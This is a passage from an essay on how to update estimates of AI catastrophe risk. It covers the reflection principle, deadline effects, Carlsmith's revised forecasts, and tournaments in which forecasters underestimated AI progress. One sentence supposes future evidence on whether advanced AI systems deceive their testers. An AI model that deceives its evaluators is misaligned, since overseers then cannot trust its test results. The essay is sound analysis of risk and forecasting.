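P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI)

If she becomes certain that AGI is coming and learns nothing else, her credence in doom rises to P(doom | AGI), which is her old credence divided by P(AGI). Confirmation can therefore multiply her credence by at most 1/P(AGI). If P(AGI) starts at 50%, full confirmation doubles her credence in doom, and news that only raises P(AGI) to 75% multiplies it by 1.5.

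| Credence that AGI will be built | Largest possible factor | An estimate of 5% becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 5.6% |
| 65% | 1.54 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% |

The more confident people already are that AGI is coming, the less their worry can rise just because AGI seems more likely. Someone who thinks AGI is 90% likely can let her worry grow by only a ninth for this reason, however impressive the next models are. If seeing one of those models doubles her worry, she can't explain the change by saying that AGI now seems more likely.

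Carlsmith's 5% estimate was based on a 65% chance of the relevant kind of AI. Raising that chance to 100% would alone have raised the estimate to only 7.7%, so something else must also have contributed to his later move above 10%.

The condition that she learns nothing else is demanding, because evidence that AGI is coming is usually also evidence about when. She might give a 15% chance to AGI arriving soon, with a 20% risk in that case because nobody would be ready, and a 50% chance to its arriving later, with a 4% risk. Her overall risk estimate is then 5%, and her total probability of AGI is 65%, as in Carlsmith's report. If she learns that AGI is coming soon, she should move to 20%, four times her starting estimate and well above the 7.7% ceiling. That is legitimate if she already thought early arrival was more dangerous. If this occurs to her only after the new model frightens her, it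 may be a good argument, but it wasn't part of her old estimate.

### Quiet years before a deadline

Time alone can push an estimate down. Let a person believe that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year up to the end of 2050, and none after that. With n years left, her credence that it will happen is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

At the end of 2026, with 24 years to go, her probability of a catastrophe is 21.4%. If 2027 passes without one, it falls to 20.6%, and if there is still none by the end of 2038, it is down to 11.4%. She was 99% sure that the first fall would happen, but this is balanced by a 1% chance that a catastrophe in 2027 would raise her probability by nearly 79 points. Forecasters call these "constant hazard" questions and routinely lower their answers as time passes. A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* recalled discussions of a steady downward trend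 in prediction markets on whether someone would assassinate Vladimir Putin by a given date.

Her estimate falls because fewer years remain before the deadline, though she still thinks each coming year is as dangerous as the last. If the question had no deadline and the yearly risk stayed at 1% forever, a quiet year would not change her estimate. So a person who reports a lower p(doom) "by 2050" than she gave five years ago may not have become more optimistic about AI.

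Her worry about the immediate future can even increase while the total falls. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes this effect, which many people find hard to believe. In *Diminishing Hopes*, a version on the mathematics site Cut the Knot, someone looks for a document that has an 80% chance of being in a desk, with each of the desk's eight drawers equally likely. After n empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all is (8 − n)/(10 − n), which is 67% after four drawers and 33% after seven. The chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − n), which grows from 10% at the start to 17% after four and 33% after seven. Someone who expects AGI within eight years or not at all, with no year likelier than another, is in the same position. Each year without AGI should lower her probability that it will ever come and raise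 her probability that it will come in the next year.

### Good forecasts that trend

Yudkowsky has written that a better reasoner spends her life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" years after she did, while her own beliefs move at random. He wondered whether Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, would do better if it predicted what its own forecast would be in three years. Gregory Lewis replied that a trend is poor evidence of irrationality, because good forecasts routinely trend.

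Deadlines explain some of these trends, but Lewis thinks the effect is much more general. In January 2022 he might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning that year's French presidential election. Since most of what he knew favoured Macron, he would expect the next thing he learned to do so too. Favourable news might raise his forecast to 63%, and unfavourable news might lower it to 54%. For those numbers to average 60%, favourable news must be twice as likely as unfavourable news. If favourable news keeps coming, each piece raises his forecast a little and makes him more confident that the next will be favourable too, so his forecasts climb steadily toward 100%. Afterwards they seem to have risen too slowly, though each was reasonable when he made it.

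Lewis sums this up by saying that, other things equal, a person's current credence governs the bias in her future updates. The qualification is needed because the woman in the boat starts at 8%, and her credence will probably go up. Lewis also notes that someone who expects Macron to win can still expect the economic news to be bad for him.

Lewis also warns people against taking credit when the crowd moves toward them. Suppose the crowd correctly puts 90% on each of ten questions, while one forecaster puts 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen. The crowd moves toward her on those nine, so she seems to have been ahead of it, but her error on the tenth outweighs her gains on the rest. Her Brier score, a measure of error where lower is better, is 0.196, against 0.180 for the crowd. To find out whether forecasters really are too slow, Lewis would check a long record of questions. They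 are too slow if events they rate at 80% happen much more often than that, and the gap widens the longer they have followed a question.

A trend is still some evidence that forecasters are updating too slowly. One reader pointed out in reply to Lewis that slow updating is common, and that slow updaters produce more trends than good forecasters do. The reader guessed that a pattern like the one on Metaculus was about twice as likely if the forecasters were sluggish, but admitted to making the number up. Another reader thought Yudkowsky had meant only the forecasts of AI progress, not trends in general.

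The same dispute surrounds a slogan that Carlsmith quotes from Connor Leahy, a campaigner on AI risk, who told people to "just update all the way". *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* replies with a model in which AI destroys humanity unless someone first works out how to make its goals match what people want. For example, suppose that the catastrophe will come in ten years if nobody finds a solution, and that, as seen from today, the chance of finding one is 8% in each of those years, or 80% in total. A person's credence in catastrophe starts at 20%, then rises to 33% after five years without a solution and 71% after nine. At every stage it is more likely to rise than to fall. But if she noticed the trend early and jumped to 71%, she would be ignoring the very probable discovery of a solution, which would take her credence to zero.

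The post does describe a case in which the slogan is good advice. Some people believe AI is safe because of one obstacle, such as its inability to make long plans. If that obstacle disappears, they should immediately adopt the view they would have held without it, rather than shift gradually while they look for another obstacle.

In the discussion below the post, one reader argued that a steady climb could be a reason to move back toward one's earlier belief. Suppose a woman hears one acquaintance after another announce that they now fear AI. She cannot judge the technical argument that persuaded them, so each announcement moves her a little. If the same argument persuaded them all, she may have counted it many times, and following the trend further would make the error worse. Another reader objected that nobody knows where "all the way" is until the updates stop. This is the slogan's main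 weakness as a method, because a person has to estimate what she would believe at the end to know how far to go, and once she can do that, the trend adds very little.

### Learning about a slowly changing process

Economists have studied a harder case, in which rational forecasters err in the same direction for decades. From 1981 to 2019, professional forecasts made a year ahead overestimated the interest rate on three-month US government debt by an average of 0.7 percentage points. When rates fell, the forecasters kept expecting them to rise again. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) propose that the forecasters were learning, correctly but very slowly, how interest rates behave. The usual conclusion had been that they were irrational or badly informed.

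In Farmer and colleagues' model, the interest rate is the sum of two parts that nobody can observe separately. One part drifts and need not return to its earlier level, while the other fades to zero after a shock. A forecaster has to estimate how much of the rate's movement comes from each part and how quickly the temporary part fades. In 1951, when the model begins, forecasters had good reason to think most movements were temporary because, as Farmer and colleagues point out, the yield on long-term British government debt had not risen above 6% in more than two centuries. American rates then climbed for about thirty years and fell over the next few decades. Simulated forecasters who started with the 1951 view and updated by Bayes' rule every year made nearly the same errors as real forecasters.

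The real process might differ from the model, so the economists also ran simulations in which they set the true process themselves. Forecasters who began by underestimating how long changes in the rate would last repeatedly erred in one direction, and those who began by overestimating it repeatedly erred in the other. Those whose beliefs were centred on the truth showed almost no such pattern. After nearly 70 simulated years, the forecasters who had started too low were still well short of the right values. They learned slowly because each quarter's figure is good evidence about the current rate but very weak evidence about the long run, and a lasting change looks much like a temporary one that fades slowly.

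Someone who knows the true process can foresee the learners' beliefs drifting toward it, as the theorem about outsiders would suggest. The learners cannot exploit the pattern, because at every stage they expect their future errors to average zero. In the model, starting with no firm opinion barely reduced the size of the errors. The result is a limited defence of the real forecasters, because Farmer and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs that best reproduced the errors, and then argued that those beliefs were reasonable for 1951. They showed that rational learning *could* have produced the record, so a run of errors is not enough to establish that the forecasters were irrational.

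AI forecasters can use part of this defence. They can learn the long-run pace of AI progress only slowly from short-run data, since a burst of progress may start a lasting trend or come before another slump. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021, which started from an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so progress would have to stall before then unless AGI came first. The doubling time turned out to be closer to six to ten months, and each doubling improved AI more than people had expected. Someone who accepted the argument would have been surprised by AI's progress in the same direction year after year, but might still have reasoned well from what she knew.

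The defence applies to surprises about the process itself. It works for someone who considered a reasonably broad range of possible paces for AI progress, was wrong about which was most likely, and updated as evidence came in. It is weaker for anyone who was dogmatic at the start, and for forecasts of things that repeat quickly enough to learn from, such as the daily and yearly cycles of the weather. It does not help someone whose forecasts of AI progress were right, because slow learning about the pace of AI cannot explain why a model that arrived when she expected frightened her.

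## Whether to trust a later, more frightened self

The averaging rule describes an ideal reasoner, who never forgets what she has learned, never panics and sees everything that her beliefs imply. A real person who expects a future AI system to frighten her first has to decide whether she will understand the danger better then than she does now. Her estimate today should reflect some of that fear if she will, but not if she will only be rattled.

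### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should always trust their later selves. His reflection principle concerns what someone should believe now if she finds out what her later credence will be. Write Cr₀ for her credences today and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. For any claim A and any number r, the principle requires:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

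Under the reflection principle, if she learned that she would put doom at 50% next year, she should put it at 50% now. If she doesn't know what she will think next year, her credence today should be the average of the credences she might have then, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This is stronger than the averaging rule because it applies to the credences she will actually have, for whatever reason, and not only to those her evidence would justify.

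Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that GPT-6 will frighten her into putting doom at 50%. She regards this reaction as overblown, and thinks the chance of doom in those futures is really 20%. A trader can take her money in three steps, again ignoring the problem of collecting:

1. Today she agrees that if she reaches 50%, she will sell the trader a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. The price is $20, which she now considers fair.
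2. Today she also accepts a side bet. She wins $6 if she reaches 50% and pays $24 if she doesn't. That is fair by her estimate too, since 0.8 × 6 equals 0.2 × 24.
3. If she does reach 50%, the trader offers to sell the ticket back to her for $50, which she now thinks it is worth.

If GPT-6 frightens her, she loses $30 on the ticket and wins $6, and if it doesn't, she pays $24. Either way she loses $24, whether or not doom occurs.

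In Carlsmith's version of the bet, the woman loses money because she failed to foresee her reaction. Van Fraassen's argument also applies to someone who foresaw her reaction and decided to discount it. That makes the argument more powerful but also more suspect, because discounting a foreseen reaction is sometimes right.

### When a later self deserves no trust

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which the principle fails badly. In one, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not start believing now that she can fly. In another, from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this particular dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 10%, so under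 the principle, she should adopt that credence now, while she is eating it.

Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would drive him mad. He made his case there without the betting argument.

Briggs points out that a woman who expects to take LSQ will lose money to a clever trader, but only because she correctly foresees that she will make a bad bet while drugged. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from incoherence, such as giving 60% to rain and 60% to no rain. A set of bets at those prices loses money in every possible situation, including ones where the bettor has different beliefs. The LSQ taker's bets lose money only in situations where she ends up with the beliefs she fears. Self-doubt can be entirely reasonable, so the betting argument doesn't show that everyone must defer.

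Briggs replaces the principle with a qualified one. A person must follow it if she is certain that her new evidence will be true and that she will respond to it by Bayes' rule. Since almost nobody is certain of both, Briggs adds a version with a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which she now expects a later credence of r to overshoot what her evidence supports. Patrick Maher's example of a magician named Persi shows how to calculate it. Persi is about to announce the result of a coin toss, and there is a 90% chance that he knows it. If he doesn't, he will guess. He is so eloquent that his listener will be certain of whatever he announces. If he announces heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. The announcement therefore supports a credence of 95% in heads, and the listener's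 certainty overshoots by five points. If she learns in advance that she will be certain of heads, she should move to 95%.

The woman who expects to reach 50% after seeing a scary-smart GPT-6 can use the same correction. If she trusts that reaction fully, her present credence in doom is 42%. If she expects it to overshoot by ten points, she should treat the 50% as 40%, and her present credence becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. If she expects an overshoot of 30 points, she gets 18%, the same figure she would have reached if she had never properly imagined the frightening model. She needs a reason to expect such a large error if she has considered her later reaction and dismissed it, while her estimate is still incomplete if she never considered that reaction.

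A person should therefore defer to a later self who has more evidence and reasons no worse. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, similarly reads van Fraassen's original rule as one about learning and other changes for the better. The later self need not be perfect. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's character Rational Joe, who sometimes gives evidence too much weight and sometimes too little. Joe has no reason to expect more errors of one kind than of the other, so his expected overshoot is zero and he should defer to his later self.

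*Deference, respect and intensionality* argues that whether someone must defer to a person at a given time can depend on how she identifies that person and time. She can sensibly defer to "myself a month after GPT-6 comes out", but not to "myself when I am most frightened", because the second description selects the later self for her fear. Suppose the woman at 42% takes the higher of her credences before and after the release. The higher one is 50% with a probability of 80% and 42% with a probability of 20%, so it averages 48.4%. Even if she reasons flawlessly at every moment, her most worried self is on average more worried than she ought to be now.

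### Why distant dangers feel unreal

When Carlsmith first heard of AI risk in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously but struggled to picture what it described. Nuclear war made him think of charred cities and poisoned ash, but AI risk only made him think of vague nanobots. Many of the people he met through this work were also convinced by the argument but still expected, at gut level, that life would go on as normal. At the time, he took this as an important sign that the argument might be wrong. He still gives his gut some weight, but less than he did then.

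One of his reasons is the experience of soldiers. Some young men enlist dreaming of glory and come home with a very different picture of war. Before they left, they might well have said that the trenches would be awful and that they would probably see friends die, but they believed this in the abstract, among flags and crisp uniforms. Grace, who supplied the comparison with war, remarked that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

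His other main example is a terminal diagnosis. Everyone knows they will die, yet a patient who sees her scans and hears an estimate in months often seems to learn it for the first time. Her earlier calm was little evidence that she would live forever, because she would have felt equally calm either way. Similarly, if a person who feels nothing about AI risk would feel nothing even if the danger were great, her calm is very weak evidence about how great it is.

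Carlsmith calls the experience of discovering this gap "noticing your non-confusion", a phrase from a conversation with Trevor Levin. A person who is surprised in the ordinary way learns that her beliefs were wrong, but in these cases she looks back and finds that she had said all along that it would happen. Carlsmith had used the voice assistant Siri and knew that AI would improve, but some part of him had never put the two together to imagine simply talking to a clever machine. When he did talk to one, he felt himself update. Someone who notices this probably had information that she was not using.

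The soldier and the patient show only that people fail to *feel* distant dangers. Both could still have given accurate probabilities. The patient would have put her chance of dying one day at 100% even before the scans, which changed when she expected to die and how real it seemed. Weak feelings produce low estimates only if people base their estimates on their feelings, as many probably do with AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has himself put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". If he is right, people who don't feel distant dangers will give estimates that are too low. The problem should be smaller for someone who estimates each part of the risk separately and combines the results, though Carlsmith's own report suggests that it doesn't go away.

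### How Carlsmith revised his 5%

Carlsmith revised his estimate of AI risk by considering how afraid his future self would be. His report implied a risk of roughly 8% in a world with the relevant systems, and he expected his future self to be more afraid than that figure suggested. In May 2022, he raised his total estimate above 10%. If he kept his 65% chance of such systems unchanged, this raised the implied figure above 15%. He made the revision ten months before GPT-4's release, so he was not reacting to that model.

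The report's structure helps explain how the first number could have come out too low. Carlsmith gave 65% to the claim that powerful AI systems would become possible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to the claim that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones. To end at 5%, the probabilities of the remaining three claims had to multiply to about 24%. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, so a reader estimating the chance that humanity loses power for good is supposed to imagine that these systems already exist and have done more than $1 trillion of damage while seeking power. In 2021 it was easy to answer as if none of that had happened. Carlsmith warned in the report that people may find it hard to imagine learning that the earlier claims are true.

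There is a case for the original 5%, which he had called "highly-unstable" from the start. He had tried to allow for two general doubts. The whole story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and the people he discussed it with were mostly friends and colleagues who were unusually worried about AI. He might forget both doubts once he faced a superhuman machine. The first should largely fade by then, since much of the specific story would have come true, but the second would still apply, because his friends would presumably still be the same sort of people. So he should have raised his estimate to reflect the fear he expected to feel, though perhaps with some discount.

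### Phobias and habits

A person with a phobia of flying knows that once she boards, she will think a crash much more likely than she does now. Carlsmith, who raises this case as an objection to his own argument, agrees that she should not become more worried in advance. Her fear comes on every flight, safe or unsafe, so it is no evidence about this one. Fear of AI might be similar. Plenty of people would be shaken by *any* machine that could outdo them at science and persuasion, even a perfectly safe one. They would then be reacting to the machine's capabilities, which they may have predicted correctly years before.

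Carlsmith says that whether to trust a later, more frightened self is a judgement call, and that he tends to trust his future self because that self will have far more data. He also compares a journalist who may have the accurate casualty count with a soldier on the ground who knows what a casualty is. This comparison supports him less than it seems to, because a credence in doom is more like the journalist's count. Direct experience may teach a person how bad something is without teaching her how likely it is. His point about data is stronger. By the time advanced AI systems exist, people should know something about whether researchers can supervise them and whether they deceive their testers. A later self who has read those results deserves much more deference than one who has had an unnerving conversation with a chatbot.

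Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, discusses a related puzzle in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He sometimes checks whether he is dreaming, and always concludes that he is awake. Because he almost never manages to complete the check while asleep, completing it is good evidence that he is awake. He argues that a "yes" can be informative even when the only alternative is no answer.

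A gut feeling may not respond to distant dangers of any kind and still be fairly reliable when something is close enough to trigger it. So Carlsmith can give little weight to feeling calm about a machine that doesn't exist yet, while taking alarm at a real one seriously. This defence doesn't justify discounting calm he feels in front of the machine itself, because by then his gut has something to react to.

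People sometimes react surprisingly little when a development they once feared arrives. Carlsmith suggests several reasons. Some achievements, such as beating humans at chess, turned out to be weaker evidence than people had expected. People also get used to things quickly. And someone who imagined the arrival of advanced AI may have pictured a stranger world than one where she still has the same flat and the same bad back, so she may conclude that this cannot be what she feared.

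According to Carlsmith, if looking at an advanced system and feeling afraid would be a reason to worry, then looking at it and feeling reassured has to be a reason to worry less. A worried person therefore can't trust her later self's fear while dismissing her later self's calm as habit. This must be right as a default, but there can be exceptions. Briggs's correction can differ from one later credence to another, so someone with good evidence that people habituate to danger faster than they panic could discount calm more heavily than fear. That evidence would have to be independent of her distrust of calm.

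Carlsmith faced the calm version of this problem when he took a job at Anthropic in 2025. By his own account, he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there. Briggs describes a similar invented case. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at William James University, where the whole faculty thinks people may choose what to believe, and she expects to leave believing in God. Whether she should now become more religious depends on whether she thinks the university will teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, ruin her standards, or do some of each.

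In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith lists ways the job could distort his views. A company can be an echo chamber, and salary and shares give an employee reasons to think well of it. He planned to stay in touch with people who hold other views and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But he refused to promise that nothing he learned would bring his views closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. Demski similarly advises that finding a bias in one's thinking is no reason to shut off that part of it altogether. Carlsmith had also published many of his views before he joined, which should make it easier to check later whether an argument or his surroundings changed his mind.

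### Changing one's mind by thinking

People haven't worked out everything their own beliefs imply. A woman who has always put the risk from AI at 10% might sit down one evening, divide the future into cases for the first time and arrive at 42% without any new evidence. She could not have allowed for this change in advance without first doing the reasoning that led to it.

Limited attention also makes estimates swing. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, has reported that his level of concern rises and falls as Carlsmith's does. Earlier calculations showed that an ideal reasoner should almost never expect many such swings. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may only be able to hold some of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which considerations are prominent that day. Carlsmith wondered whether the average of a person's estimates over time would still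 obey the usual rules.

Averaging the estimates a person makes in different moods generally won't give the estimate she would reach with everything in mind. Suppose a woman puts the probability of doom at 20%, or odds of one to four, before she thinks about two further considerations. One multiplies the odds by four, the other divides them by four, and neither affects the force of the other. On days when she remembers only the alarming one, her odds are one to one and she says 50%. On days when she remembers only the comforting one, they are one to sixteen and she says about 6%. If the two kinds of day are equally common, her average is 28%. With both considerations in mind she would say 20%, because they cancel. She would do better to write both down and think about them together than to average her estimates across moods or defer to whichever mood she expects to be in next.

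Very small probabilities are the least stable. A person whose figure for AI risk is just a way of saying "no" has no considered expectations about her later beliefs, so she can't apply the reflection principle until she has made a proper estimate.

Some people respond to this fallibility with a general rule such as "people who panic about new technology are usually wrong", which Demski considers a misuse of the averaging rule. The averaging rule applies to a person's reasoning in all its detail, and a broad category leaves out most of what she knows about that reasoning. His toy example is a man who badly wants 8 + 8 to be 12. The man's reasoning in general is suspect, but if he does the sum, his wish is unlikely to change the answer. Similarly, someone who suspects that she has panicked about AI can go through the six claims in Carlsmith's report and ask which of her probabilities has changed,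 and what changed it. If she can't find one, that counts somewhat against the new estimate, but Demski also points out that people can have good reasons they can't put into words.

Demski's advice about clever arguers also helps when the fear comes from other people. A campaigner presents the evidence that suits the campaign, and a listener who forgets this will be too easily persuaded. Ignoring the campaigner completely is also a mistake, since the same standard would require rejecting a mathematical proof from anyone who had only looked for proofs on one side. Demski suggests estimating how convincing the case would probably sound, given how selective the speaker is, and then updating on the difference between that estimate and how convincing it actually sounds. A listener who expected an eloquent case for doom and heard a mediocre one should become *less* worried.

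### An inconsistent past

Suppose someone once agreed with Thorstad's original figure of 0.00002% and then, after some frightening demonstrations, finds herself at 20%. Her credence has risen a millionfold, and by the limit on rises in credence, she should originally have given such a rise at most a one-in-a-million chance. She may be tempted to settle on a figure much lower than 20%, reasoning that the demonstrations cannot have been *that* surprising.

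But the limit on how likely such a rise was assumes that her old estimate and her reasoning since then were both sound. Suppose that, looking back, she thinks there was a 10% chance that the old figure was careless, and a 10% chance that a careless figure would lead to a revision this large. The chance of both is 1%. The chance that the old figure was sound and the rise happened anyway is less than one in a million, so carelessness is more than 10,000 times as likely an explanation. She may also be panicking now. She can't use the old number to rule that out or to show that panic is more likely than carelessness, so she has to look at the evidence and arguments themselves.

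Choosing an estimate between her old and new ones would not make her more consistent either. If she moves only to 1%, she has still raised her estimate by a factor of 50,000, and neither her old nor her new reasoning supports that number. The reflection principle doesn't help here, because it requires a person to adopt now the beliefs she expects to hold later, provided she trusts her later self, but doesn't require the later self to preserve her earlier beliefs.

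Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better estimate. He thinks that embarrassment, status and loyalty to a group stop people from changing their minds far more often than respect for their earlier mathematics does. Christiano had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but in September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His earlier optimism is a reason to doubt the new warning only if the evidence for that optimism still holds.

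The same applies to someone who was nearly certain of doom and then sees signs of hope. In either case, the earlier self may have known something the later one overlooks, so it is worth rereading any written record of the old reasons before dropping the old estimate.

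## Whether AI forecasts have drifted in a foreseeable direction

Someone who has become more worried about AI cannot easily tell whether her old estimate was careless. The forecasts of many people over several years are better evidence, because careless habits lead to the same mistake repeatedly. If forecasters have revised in the same direction on one AI question after another, anyone who relies on their present forecasts should consider moving further in that direction now. There is a fairly good record of forecasts about what AI systems can do, but a much thinner one of forecasts about catastrophe, where survey medians have hardly moved.

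### Testing for foreseeable error

A single rise in a forecast doesn't show predictable drift, and even a run of rises can occur without it if the forecaster was also allowing for an unlikely large fall. The average change over many questions, counting falls as negative, should be near zero.

The number of questions needed to detect a foreseeable drift depends on how closely the questions are related. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities on ten questions, and each probability is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount. If the questions are unrelated, the chance that all ten probabilities rise is one in 1,024, and she should suspect her method if it happens. But if all ten questions are about AI, and she gave a 25% chance to a general speed-up in the field that would raise every probability, then the chance of ten rises was at least 25%. In that case, she learns little more from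 ten rises than from one.

Augenblick and Rabin developed a test for a related fault, which is changing one's mind too much or too little for what one learns. It uses the same identity as the p(1 − p) rule: on average, the squared changes in a credence should add up to the fall in uncertainty. For a single change from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to:

(2p − 1) × (p − q)

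This is positive whenever a credence above 50% falls or a credence below 50% rises. A forecaster whose total is well above zero therefore tends to drift back toward 50%. She may be overreacting to each piece of news, or forgetting older evidence when new evidence arrives. If her total is well below zero, she seems to react too little or cling to her first opinion.

In Augenblick and Rabin's example, Abigail's credence that the Republicans will win an election goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her squared changes add up to 0.21, yet she ends slightly less certain than she began. This record alone is only weak evidence of bad reasoning. For a question that starts at 50%, the squared changes should total 0.25 on average, but Augenblick and Rabin would need a total of about 2.7 to reject good reasoning with 95% confidence, so they pooled many questions.

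Augenblick and Rabin's main data came from a forecasting tournament on world events between 2011 and 2014, in which 3,408 volunteers gave nearly 600,000 probabilities on 291 events. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. Among those who made more forecasts than average, this excess was consistent within individuals, with a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year. The organisers paid for participation, not accuracy, so carelessness may explain some of the excess, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random slips would have to be implausibly large to explain all of it.

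They also tested an algorithm that estimates each baseball team's chance of winning as the game goes on, and its probabilities moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved nearly 5% too much, or about 1% once they removed very small trades. Betting markets may cancel out some of the excess movement in individual opinions.

These results count against the idea that forecasters are sluggish in general, since the typical volunteer changed her mind too much on world events. They do not rule out a steady drift, which this test is bad at detecting. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 75% on every question, whatever the evidence, passes the test because her squared change (0.0625) equals her fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 60% instead of the correct 50% but then updated correctly. Even with 100 questions, the test flagged these people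 hardly more often than faultless ones. Averaging the changes worked better, but it caught the error only 11% of the time with ten questions and 52% with a hundred. There are at most a few dozen scored questions about AI, and many overlap.

In tournaments of this kind, the more accurate forecasters have tended to revise often and in small steps, while weaker ones either kept their first answer or made rare, large changes. This fits the finding about excess movement, since ten one-point changes add 0.001 to a person's squared movement, compared with 0.01 for a single ten-point change. But the link between frequent revision and accuracy is only a correlation. People who revise often are probably also following the news more closely, and someone who revised as often without doing that reading would just add noise.

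Good overall accuracy also doesn't rule out a bias about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the platforms' probabilities implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

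### The 2022 tournament

The best early evidence on AI forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

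Four of the AI questions produced large surprises. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

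| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The results are plainly related, since a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at reading too. But however closely they are related, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the superforecasters were badly surprised whatever the relationship between the results. The experts were less surprised, and a reasonable forecaster could have been that far off through bad luck.

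By contrast, both groups overestimated progress on the climate questions. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about the technologies they study.

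Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule. Someone forecasting in 2022 where AI would be in 2025 would have done well to extend its current rate of improvement without assuming a slowdown.

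### The expert panel

One bad surprise could be an accident, but the same mistake by forecasters who could have read about the first would be stronger evidence of a foreseeable drift. The Institute has since collected forecasts that help test for this. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public every month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and policy researchers.

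*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) summarises the panel's first surveys, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. An earlier survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for a similar achievement. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the problems, on the equations of fluid flow. That is compatible with the panel's 60%, but spreading the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have implied only about a 5% chance of a solution so soon.

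The fourth survey, or "wave", ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, after the Forecasting Research Institute had published its finding that forecasters underestimated AI. It asked about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, so the miss is smaller than the gap of about five years suggests.

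Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the panel, found the same pattern when he scored a wider set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecast. AI passed that figure a year early, at 40%, and had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts were somewhat closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

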